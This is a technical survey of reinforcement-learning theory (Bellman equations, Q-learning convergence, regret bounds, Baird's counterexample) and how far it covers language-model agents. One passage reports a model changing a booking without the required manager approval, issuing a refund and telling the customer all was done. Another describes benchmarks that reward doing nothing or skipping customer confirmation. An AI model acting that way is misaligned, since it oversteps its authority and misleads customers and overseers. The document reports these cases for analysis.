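# Formal guarantees for reinforcement learning and for decisions by language-model agents

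## Decision problems, returns and the parts of a guarantee

Reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn, by trial and error, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Theorists have proved that some of its algorithms eventually reach the best possible behaviour, and have proved results about how much reward algorithms lose while learning and how many attempts they need. A language-model agent also chooses a sequence of actions. It consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ordinary software that carries out what the model writes, such as a search, a database update or a refund. Most of what people know about the quality of its decisions comes from running it and counting successes. Whether the theorems are useful for such an agent depends on exactly what each one covers, so this section first defines the terms they use.

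### A refund desk as a decision process

The theory's basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state. Its defining assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

As an example, an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. Each request is one episode with a horizon H of two steps. A request starts in the state "unchecked", where the agent can pay, refuse or look up the order. In this example, 60% of requests qualify under the shop's rules, so a look-up leads to the state "eligible" with probability 0.6 and to "ineligible" with probability 0.4. The look-up itself earns nothing. Paying or refusing closes the case, and earns 1 if the agent pays a request that qualifies or refuses one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise.

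A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. To avoid confusion, this report calls the shop's refund policy "the shop's rules". The return is the total reward of an episode, r₁ + r₂ + … up to step H. Problems with no fixed end usually use a discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less.

Two value functions make policies comparable. V^π(s) is the expected return from state s for an agent that follows π. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows π from then on. With a fixed horizon both also depend on the step h, since less reward remains to collect near the end. A star marks the values under the best policy, and the Bellman optimality equation ties them together. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*,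 give it in this form:

V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ E[ rₕ + V⋆ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) | sₕ = s, aₕ = a ]

with V⋆ equal to zero after the last step. In words: the value of a state is the best that any single action can achieve, counting its immediate reward and the value of wherever it leads. The expectation on the right is Q⋆ₕ(s, a), so the best policy picks the action with the largest Q⋆.

We solve the equation backwards, starting at step 2. There, the value is 1 whether the request is eligible and the agent pays it, or ineligible and the agent refuses it. At step 1, looking up the order is therefore worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, while paying without checking is worth 0.6 and refusing without checking is worth 0.4, so the best policy is to look up the order first.

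Discounting can overturn that. The reward after a look-up arrives one step later, so the look-up is worth 0.9 with γ = 0.9 but only 0.5 with γ = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for paying at once. If a shop chose γ = 0.5, its optimal agent would refund everybody. A policy is optimal only for a stated return, so a theorem about reaching the optimum doesn't help if the stated return is wrong.

### Convergence, regret and sample complexity

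The calculation above used the 60% figure. In a learning problem, the agent isn't given that figure and has to find it out from its own episodes. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines the usual measures of success using one quantity, the shortfall Δₖ, which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy the algorithm uses in episode k.

Convergence is the property that the shortfall vanishes in the limit:

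P( Δₖ → 0 as k → ∞ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small allowance for bad luck. It answers the question of whether the algorithm gets there at all, and gives no date.

Regret is the running total of the shortfall over T episodes:

R(T) = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ, summed up to k = T

Regret measures the total return an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy. An agent that pays every request unchecked falls 0.4 short in each episode, so its regret after T episodes is 0.4T. A good learning algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

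Sample complexity is the number of trials before one can rely on the result:

n(ε, δ) = the smallest n for which P( Δₙ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here Δₙ is the shortfall of the policy the algorithm outputs after n episodes, and ε is the acceptable error. Dann and colleagues use a closely related guarantee, which limits the number of episodes, anywhere in the run, in which the shortfall exceeds ε. This limit must hold with probability 1 − δ. Researchers call such results PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds.

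Dann and colleagues point out that neither a PAC bound nor a regret bound implies convergence. An algorithm can satisfy a PAC bound and stay ε/2 short of the best policy in every episode, because the bound ignores errors below ε. An algorithm with low regret can still make the worst possible choice infinitely often, as long as those choices become increasingly rare. In their medical example, a few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many mild side effects, even though the difference matters to patients.

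### One step of a language-model agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, and a refund agent could use the same one. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, the shop's rules and the customer's message. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model then samples new tokens, which form either a message to the customer or a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. If it is a tool call, the software runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message and no further call.

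The old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the server doesn't need to store anything between requests. Only the text changes between two steps of an episode. Once the text grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, so the text is not always a complete record.

In this setting, the agent cannot see most of the state. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a retail desk and an airline desk, the agent can reach the database only through tool calls, and a second language model plays the customer. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) writes such a task as a partially observable MDP. The true state includes the company's records and what the customer has not yet mentioned, and the policy acts on the history of observations and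 actions. A standard fix, given in the definitions of *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), is to replace the hidden state with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given the history. This restores the Markov property. The refund example did this implicitly, since "unchecked" stands for a 60% belief that the request qualifies. A language model receives the raw history, and nothing in the loop requires it to compute a belief.

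Researchers also differ over what counts as one action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, treats everything the model writes in a single call as one action. The second choice makes episodes far shorter, but the state space is very large under both. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of a thousand tokens, so a bound that grows with the number of states still holds but is useless.

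### What "learning" means for such an agent

RL fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports a case from Microsoft's tests in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that needs a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, issued a refund and told the traveller that everything was done. After 50 steps of RL fine-tuning on other tasks, the same model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts.

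In-context learning changes a model's behavior by changing the text in its prompt, without changing its weights. In Reflexion, for example, a model writes a comment on each finished episode, and later prompts include these comments. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) tested Reflexion and other agent designs in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*.

A frozen model that starts every request with a fresh prompt does neither. It applies the same policy to request 10,000 as to request 1, so there is no convergence to analyze. If the mix of requests stays the same, the shortfall per request is a constant Δ, and the regret after T requests is Δ × T.

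In-context learning is hard to classify. Arumugam and Griffiths define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a sequence of policies, one per episode, each a function of everything that happened in earlier episodes. A model with frozen weights meets that definition if the surrounding software carries the history from one request to the next, but not if the software clears it each time. Whether a regret theorem could apply to a given agent may therefore depend on a single line of that software's code.

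### The five slots of a guarantee

Any guarantee about decisions has five parts: its subject, the set of environments it covers, the quantity it bounds, the probability that the bound holds, and the amount of data needed before it holds. The subject can be a learning algorithm, a fixed policy, or one action (such as "this refund is below the approval limit").

A theorem by Dann and colleagues about their algorithm UBEV has all five parts. UBEV estimates transitions and rewards from its own episodes and makes optimistic assumptions where the data leave these uncertain. Li and colleagues provide a contrasting example, the score of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each attempted 20 times. They report pass@1, the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass^20, the share of tasks on which all 20 attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced measures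 like pass^20. A task on which 18 of 20 attempts succeed counts as 0.9 toward pass@1 and 0 toward pass^20.

| Slot | Theorem on UBEV (Dann and colleagues) | Score of Claude Opus 5 (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What it is about | A learning algorithm | A fixed policy: one model with its prompt and tools |
| Which environments | Every episodic MDP with S states, A actions, horizon H and rewards from 0 to 1 | 507 tasks in five business domains, with a simulated user |
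| What quantity | The number of episodes with a shortfall above ε, for every ε at once | 66.50% pass@1 and 47.53% pass^20 |
| With what probability | At least 1 − δ, for a δ fixed beforehand | None: the score is an estimate |
| After how much data | From the first episode on; the bound itself counts episodes | 10,140 attempts, from which the model learns nothing |

The theorem's bound is of order SAH⁴/ε² · min(S, 1 + εS²A), up to logarithmic factors. For the refund desk, with four states (counting "closed"), three actions, two steps and ε = 0.1, that is about 77,000 requests, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A new clerk would need rather fewer, but with no guarantee. The bound holds for every MDP of that size, including ones designed to be hard.

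In this benchmark, an attempt earns 1 if every check on the final records passes and 0 otherwise, so pass@1 estimates V^π averaged over the starting states of 507 tasks. If every task is solvable with certainty, the agent's shortfall is about 0.335. UBEV's theorem only bounds this kind of shortfall, while the benchmark measures it directly, though only for these tasks. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of them every time. If the 507 tasks were a random sample of future work, the 95% margin of error on the pass^20 figure would be about four percentage points either way. But Li and colleagues constructed the tasks for the benchmark, so that margin doesn't apply to a real shop's requests.

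People tend to skip the quantity when they state a guarantee. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing, yet scores 38% on the airline part of τ-bench and 6% on the retail part, because for some requests the right outcome is an unchanged database. The agent is also consistent, so its pass^k on the airline part is 38% for every k. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can also earn full reward for processing a return without the customer's confirmation, which their own rules forbid.

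### Two things called reinforcement learning

"Reinforcement learning" can mean the theory of learning to act in an unknown MDP. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) starts from this meaning, describing a family of methods for MDPs, some of which learn a value function while others adjust the policy directly along a gradient. The term can also mean a way of training language models, in which one samples outputs, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate the gradient, which is the direction to shift the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

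Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the second activity takes little from the first beyond its notation. In the common set-up for training on maths problems, the state is the text so far, and a single reward at the end counts equally for every token. They show that under these assumptions the MDP reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice per round, where the prompt is the context and the entire answer is the choice. In their experiments on arithmetic problems, repeated supervised training on the model's own answers, sorted by a checker into right and wrong, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning method.

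That is persuasive for maths answers but less so for a refund agent, because the agent receives database results and customer replies between model calls. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction. It models training on human preferences as a "degenerate" one-step MDP and the training of agents as a partially observable MDP.

Researchers also disagree about how much such training can add. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found, in a controlled setting, that training with sparse rewards could not take a model past the limits of its starting point, but that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward could train a model to do things it almost never did at the start. Microsoft's result is consistent with the finding on sparse rewards. The reward came only at the end of each task, and Kundu and Milletari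 report that the number of tasks Qwen3.8-27B passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In tests by Li and colleagues, the model had already solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries before this training, so the training mostly had to make existing abilities dependable.

Much of the disagreement about guarantees comes from switching between senses of "reinforcement learning" mid-argument. Certain reinforcement learning algorithms converge to the best policy in finite MDPs under stated conditions, and Qwen3.8-27B was trained with reinforcement learning. These two facts together don't imply anything about how the model handles refunds. Foster and Rakhlin leave policy-gradient methods and reinforcement learning for foundation models out of their monograph, and they note that existing guarantees for policy gradients require data that already cover the relevant states. A refund agent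 that never reached a case needing a manager's approval during training does not meet that condition.

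## Theorems on convergence

The oldest guarantees in reinforcement learning are that an algorithm's estimates approach the right values if it runs for long enough. They depend on a property of the Bellman equation that is easiest to see when the agent already knows every reward and transition probability.

### Why value iteration converges

The refund example had a last step, so one could solve it backwards. A problem with no last step needs another method. Value iteration starts from any guess Q and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to it. With discounting, that right-hand side is

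(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. T is the Bellman operator, and Q⋆ is the only function that it leaves unchanged.

Suppose that no entry of the guess is off by more than e. One sweep replaces every entry Q(s, a) with (TQ)(s, a). The reward term is exact, so it adds no error. The largest entry for the next state is off by at most e, because moving each entry by e or less cannot move the maximum by more than e. Averaging over next states doesn't increase the error, and the factor γ then shrinks it:

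max |TQ − Q⋆| ≤ γ · max |Q − Q⋆|

An operator with this property is a contraction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no value exceeds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so an initial guess of zero everywhere is off by at most 10. After k sweeps the error is at most 10 × 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 0.1 at k = 44. With γ = 0.99, shrinking the error bound by the same factor of 100 takes 459 sweeps.

These are worst cases, and the refund desk with γ = 0.9 needs only two sweeps. After the first, paying at once has the highest value, 0.6, because the entry for looking up the order is still zero. The second sweep raises that entry to its correct value, 0.9, and nothing changes afterwards.

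A small error in the values can still cause a large loss in return. If every estimated value is within e of the true value, the action with the highest estimate can be up to 2e worse than the best action. An agent that makes this mistake at every step loses up to 2e/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of 2 out of a maximum return of 10.

### Q-learning and its theorem

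Q-learning does without the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one entry per state and action. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and arriving in state y, it changes a single entry:

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(y, b) ]

The step size α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and finds the request eligible. The entry for looking up is 0, and the best entry for an eligible request is 0.5. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the entry for looking up rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045.

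The bracket is a one-sample estimate of (TQ)(x, a), so Q-learning is value iteration with noise, carried out one entry at a time. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, built a convergence proof on this view. The first complete proof came from Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.
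- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes lie between 0 and 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

Then, in any discounted MDP, every entry converges to its Q⋆ value with probability 1.

Watkins and Dayan prove this with an imaginary card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one experience. The newest card is on top of the deck, and the bottom card holds the initial table. To take action a in state x, a player goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action, and flips a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the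 initial entry for x and a, and the game ends.

The Q-learning table after n experiences contains exactly the optimal values of this game with n cards. When the newest card matches, the player skips it with probability 1 − α, which leaves the old value, and otherwise gets r plus the discounted value of the next state. The expected value therefore follows the Q-learning update rule. The rest of the proof uses the conditions to show that the game becomes indistinguishable from the real problem as the deck grows.

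The starting guess fades because the step sizes add up to infinity. The probability of flipping tails on every matching card is the product of the terms (1 − α), which goes to zero only if that sum is infinite. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product never falls below one half, so the initial entry always keeps at least half its weight.

The finite sum of the squared step sizes makes the noise in the estimate fade. Paying an unchecked request earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. With a constant step size of 0.1, the agent's estimate of the average reward, 0.6, keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.11, however long the agent learns. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

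If rewards are discounted and bounded in size by R, everything after the first s steps is worth at most γˢR/(1 − γ), so it is enough for the game to match reality over a finite number of steps. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted problems in which every episode is certain to end, such as the refund desk. Because the number of pairs is finite, a large enough deck makes the game accurate for all of them at once.

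They consider the requirement to try everything infinitely often the most important. An agent that has stopped looking up orders gets no more cards for that action, so the action's entry stops changing. They add that no method could be sure of finding the best policy under a weaker condition. The agent can otherwise choose its actions in any way. Singh and colleagues describe this freedom as an advantage of off-policy methods, which can learn about one policy while following another. Exploration can then be separate from control, whereas a convergence proof for an on-policy method has to specify how the agent explores.

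For a language-model agent whose state is the text so far, the condition fails. Customers seldom write the same message twice, so nearly every row of the table would be visited once or never. A developer could group texts into a few states, such as "unchecked" and "eligible", but the theorem then requires the Markov property to hold for the groups. The property fails if, for example, an angry customer and a calm one in the same group tend to respond differently to a refusal.

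### How many samples Q-learning needs

Learning can be extremely slow even when the conditions for convergence are met. For example, a single state that always leads back to itself with reward 0 has a true value of 0. With γ = 0.99 and step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the i-th update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01/(i + 1), so halving the initial error takes roughly 10³⁰ updates.

Better step sizes avoid this. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, analyzed Q-learning with a simulator that supplies one fresh sample for every state and action in each round. They use either a small constant step size, fixed in advance to suit the length of the run, or one that shrinks roughly like 1/(1 + (1 − γ)t). With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that brings every entry within ε of Q⋆, with high probability, is of order

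SA / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

up to logarithmic factors, for ε no larger than 1. Earlier analyses had a fifth power in place of the fourth. They also constructed an MDP with four states and two actions on which Q-learning really does need the fourth power, so no cleverer analysis can remove it. The best possible algorithm needs only the third. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them achieve this, and so does a version of Q-learning with reduced noise.

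Suppose SA = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is one per cent of the largest possible value. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Q-learning then needs 1,000 × 100⁴ = 10¹¹ samples, and the best method needs 1,000 × 100³ = 10⁹. At a thousand simulated steps per second, Q-learning would take a little over three years and the best method about twelve days.

The maximum in the update rule causes the gap. If two actions are both worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance, the larger of the two estimates averages 0.55. Q-learning passes such overestimates on from state to state. Li, Cai and colleagues show that the same algorithm reaches the third power when there is only one action, and so no maximum to take.

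In this example, even 10¹¹ samples would guarantee little about behaviour. By the earlier calculation, an error of 1 in the values allows a loss of return of up to 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, while returns range only from 0 to 100. Limiting the loss to 1 with this bound requires ε = 0.005, which multiplies the number of samples by 40,000. Many problems are easier because their best action is better than the others by a clear margin, but the general theorem also covers problems without such a margin.

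### Policy gradients with a table

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the simplest case there is again a table, now of scores θ(s, a), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: π(a|s) is proportional to exp θ(s, a). The algorithm repeatedly moves the scores in the direction that increases the expected return. For one score, that direction is

d(s) · π(a|s) · [ Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) ] / (1 − γ)

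where d(s) is the discounted share of time the policy spends in state s. The bracket, called the advantage, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average.

Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that gradient ascent on the scores converges to the optimal value, given exact gradients and a starting distribution that gives every state some probability. This needed proof because the return is not a concave function of the scores, and gradient ascent on a non-concave function can end at a poor solution. Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) that the gap between the policy's value and the optimum after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. For a bandit with K actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and equal initial probabilities, the gap is at most 5K²/t. With three actions, it is therefore at most 0.01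 after 4,500 steps.

The constant matters a great deal and in general depends on the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in the run, since the gradient contains π(a|s) as a factor. Mei and colleagues give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With initial probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy quickly approaches the best action. Swapping the first two probabilities makes the score of the second-best action initially rise more than four times as fast as that of the best action, which has to catch up later with an advantage of at most 0.1. They also prove that a bonus for randomness speeds up convergence from 1/t to an exponential rate, although the policy then converges to the one that is best for the reward plus the bonus.

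In larger problems the constant can be astronomical. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed MDPs on which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) · S^( 2^( c₂/(1 − γ) ) )

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. No state has more than three actions, the gradients are exact, and the initial policy and starting distribution are uniform, so neither noise nor bad luck is to blame.

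These MDPs are built around a chain of about 1/(1 − γ) key states. The number of steps needed to learn each state is at least roughly the number needed for the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 steps, the state twenty places later takes at least roughly 10¹⁷³. The gradient formula helps explain such delays. A good action whose payoff depends on states that the agent has not yet learned can have a negative advantage at first, so its probability falls. By the time the advantage turns positive, the probability is tiny, which makes the gradient tiny too.

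Natural policy gradient, a variant that removes the factor π(a|s) from the update, avoids this problem. It needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)²ε) steps regardless of the number of states, or about 10⁵ for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. Li, Wei and colleagues think this is one reason that PPO, a widely used related algorithm, works well in practice. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes tabular policies and exact gradients, while PPO usually trains neural networks on samples. Whether any of this applies to language models is a separate question.

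### Baird's counterexample

Large problems have too many states for a table with a separate value for each one. The agent usually uses function approximation instead, which computes the value of each state from a limited number of shared weights. An update for one state therefore also changes the estimates for others.

Divergence can occur with only two states. Let the estimated value of the first be w and that of the second 2w, and let the first always lead to the second. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is w = 0. Start at w = 10, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1. The first state's estimate is 10, while the second state's discounted estimate is 19.8, so the update raises w by a tenth of the difference, to 10.98. This also raises the second state's estimate to 21.96, and the difference grows from 9.8 to 10.76. If the agent keeps updating only the first state, w passes 100,000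 within a hundred updates.

Leemon Baird published a complete example in 1995. It has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for state 7. The agent evaluates a policy that always moves to state 7, but its data come from a different policy, which visits all seven states equally often.

The example starts with w₇ = 10 and the other weights at 1, and uses γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. States 1 to 6 then have an estimate of 3, and state 7 has an estimate of 12. Every state leads to state 7 under the policy being evaluated, so the target for each is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Compared with this target, the estimates for states 1 to 6 are 8.88 too low, and the estimate for state 7 is 0.12 too high. In an averaged sweep over all seven states, six large corrections increase the shared weight w₈,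 and one small correction decreases it.

| | Before the sweep | After the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weight w₈ | 1.000 | 1.076 |
| Estimate for states 1 to 6 | 3.000 | 3.127 |
| Estimate for state 7 | 12.000 | 12.151 |
| Gap between states 1 to 6 and their target | 8.880 | 8.903 |

The estimates have moved away from the true value of 0, and further sweeps drive the weights to infinity. A smaller step size only slows this divergence. The sweep uses exact averages, so noise is not the cause.

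This example combines function approximation, bootstrapping (using one estimate as the target for another) and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them can restore stability. Replacing function approximation with a table removes the shared weights. An agent that waits for the complete return doesn't use its own estimates as targets. An agent that followed the policy in question would spend nearly all its time in state 7, where the updates push the estimate down. Q-learning bootstraps and is off-policy by design, so it has all three elements once it uses function approximation.

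A family of algorithms called gradient TD removed the divergence in Baird's counterexample, as Yao (2023) recounts in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*. Fairbank and Alonso, in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, constructed cases showing that several major algorithms can diverge even when the agent always acts on its current value estimates. Teaching slides from autumn 2025 by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison still list the lack of stability and convergence results as a common problem of off-policy methods of this type.

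### What holds for on-policy data

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves a convergence theorem for temporal-difference learning with linear function approximation and on-policy data. The algorithm estimates the values of one fixed policy by moving the estimate for each visited state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Each estimate is a weighted sum of given features. The weights converge with probability 1 if the data come from a single endless run of the policy that keeps returning to every state, and the step sizes satisfy the same two sum conditions as in Q-learning.

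After each application of the Bellman operator, the result must be replaced by the nearest function that the features can express, and this replacement can increase the largest error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy restore the contraction argument by instead measuring the average squared error, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Under this measure, the operator for a fixed policy still shrinks errors by at least the factor γ, and the replacement never increases them. With other weights, the replacement can add more error than the operator removes, as it does in the two-state example when only the first state has nonzero weight. Conversely, they prove that for any sampling frequencies chosen without regard to the problem, the estimates diverge on some problem.

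The limit is generally not the true value function, since the features may be unable to express it. In the simplest version of the algorithm, with γ = 0.99, the error is at most about seven times the smallest error possible with those features. This factor grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Bertsekas (1995), in *Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, showed how large the error can be without discounting. In a small version of that example, an agent moves from state 3 to 2 to 1 and then stops, with rewards of −5, 0 and 10 along the way. The true values of states 3, 2 and 1 are 5, 10 and 10. If the estimate for state i must be i × w, the algorithm converges to w = −0.83, which makes all three estimates negative, while the best fit is w = 3.2.

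The theorem also covers only a fixed policy, while most users want a better one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy state that their analysis does not apply to an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to its estimates. The theorem does not extend to nonlinear approximation either. They describe a three-state problem where a nonlinear function makes the estimates spiral outwards, even with on-policy data, though they call the function "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether neural networks can fail in this way. Deep reinforcement learning often works despite combining all three ingredients of the triad, so the case for it has to come from measurements.

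### Before the limit, and after a change

A convergence theorem is about an infinite run, so nobody can verify its conditions from the log of a finite one. For example, a theorem may require the agent to try every action infinitely often, but an agent that has tried each action a thousand times may never try one of them again. Convergence also doesn't constrain early behaviour, because a run that converges would still converge if any finite sequence of decisions, however bad, were added at the start.

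The convergence theorem requires Q-learning to keep trying every action in every state, though these trials can become rare. If an agent picks a random action with probability 1/k on its k-th visit to a state, it does so infinitely often, but only about 14 times in the first million visits. Fourteen random decisions are tolerable at a refund desk, but even one is too many for an agent with permission to delete the shop's order records. After such a deletion, the agent could not return to the earlier states, as the theorem requires, unless someone restored the records. Convergence alone does not limit the reward lost during learning, which regret bounds address.

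The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. Suppose a refund agent has paid 10,000 unchecked requests, of which 60% qualified, and the shop then tightens its rules so that only 30% do. With step sizes that shrink like 1/i, the estimate is a plain average, so after another 10,000 such payments it is still 0.45. A constant step size of 0.1 closes 99% of the gap, on average, in 44 updates, by the same calculation as for value iteration. But a constant step size violates the condition on the sum of squares, so the theorem no longer applies and the estimate keeps fluctuating. A shop that revises its rules every few months would still do better with the constant step size. Foster and Rakhlin leave changing environments out of their monograph but note that they matter in deployment.

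## Theorems on regret and sample complexity

Unlike a convergence theorem, a regret bound can apply after any number of rounds. The simplest setting for such bounds is a bandit, a problem with a single state, named after slot machines. Each action is an "arm" with an unknown average reward. The agent has to find the best arm, but every pull of a worse one adds to its regret.

### Five arms

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, four others each give 1 with probability 0.4, and all give 0 otherwise. Each pull of a worse arm then lowers the expected reward by 0.2 compared with pulling the best arm. Researchers have also given this problem to language models, but the agents here are simple algorithms.

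Even a good agent has to keep pulling the worse arms now and then. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved this for every rule whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds n, whatever the payout rates. The condition excludes rules such as "always pull arm 3", which has no regret if arm 3 happens to be the best. A rule that meets the condition must, for large n, pull each worse arm at least about ln n / I times on average. Here I measures how quickly the results from that arm show that it isn't the best:

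I = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.081

With four such arms and a cost of 0.2 per pull, the regret must eventually reach about 9.9 ln n.

The logarithm arises because one of the four arms might really have a mean reward slightly above 0.6. After m pulls, such an arm still has a probability of about e^(−mI) of producing results that look like those of a 0.4 arm. A rule that stops pulling the arm at that point loses reward in nearly all the remaining rounds, so the probability of this mistake must be no more than about 1/n to keep the expected loss small. That requires m = ln n / I pulls.

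Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule, UCB1, with logarithmic regret after every number of rounds. It pulls each arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the largest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of times it has pulled arm j. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent pulls the arm and slowly grows while the agent ignores it.

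UCB1 can pull a worse arm for only three reasons: the best arm's average is too low by more than its bonus, the worse arm's average is too high by more than its bonus, or the worse arm's bonus still exceeds half the gap Δ between the two arms. Misleading averages are so rare that they add only a constant number of pulls over the whole run. The bonus becomes small enough after 8 ln n / Δ² pulls. The expected regret is therefore at most

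8 Σ (ln n / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where the sums run over the worse arms. For the five arms, this is 160 ln n + 3.4.

| Rounds | UCB1 bound | Expected loss from random choice | Largest possible loss | 9.9 ln n (Lai and Robbins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 740 | 16 | 20 | 45 |
| 10,000 | 1,477 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,214 | 160,000 | 200,000 | 136 |

After 100 rounds the bound is about 740, although no agent can lose more than 20. The bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 7,100 rounds, and it guarantees better results than random choice only after about 9,100. The figure from Lai and Robbins is also impossible at 100 rounds, since their theorem only describes large n. Neither theorem can therefore be used to judge how well an agent should do in a short run.

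UCB1 may do much better than its bound. In experiments by Auer and colleagues, UCB1-TUNED, a variant with a smaller bonus, substantially outperformed UCB1 in nearly every case, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. A rule that mostly picks the arm with the highest average reward, and explores at random less and less often, usually did best when tuned to the problem, but its performance fell quickly when it was poorly tuned.

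The logarithmic bound depends on the gaps, which the agent doesn't know. With two arms and a gap of Δ, the regret after n rounds is at most Δn, and the main term of UCB1's bound is 8 ln n / Δ. Each mistake loses little reward when the gap is small, and mistakes are easy to detect when it is large, so the worst case is in between, at Δ = √(8 ln n / n), where the two expressions are equal. For a million rounds, this gap is about 0.01 and the regret bound is about 10,500. Bounds that hold for every possible gap therefore grow like √n, as do most bounds for MDPs.

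### Optimism in an MDP

An agent has a harder task in an MDP than at a row of slot machines, because it may have to act well for several steps before it can try the action it is uncertain about. Random exploration can take exponentially long in such problems. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) extended the idea of a bonus to MDPs with an algorithm called UCBVI.

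Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities from its counts so far. It then solves the Bellman equation backwards from the last step, as we did for the refund desk, but adds a bonus to every entry:

Q(s, a) = min{ H, r(s, a) + average estimated value of the next state + bonus(s, a) }

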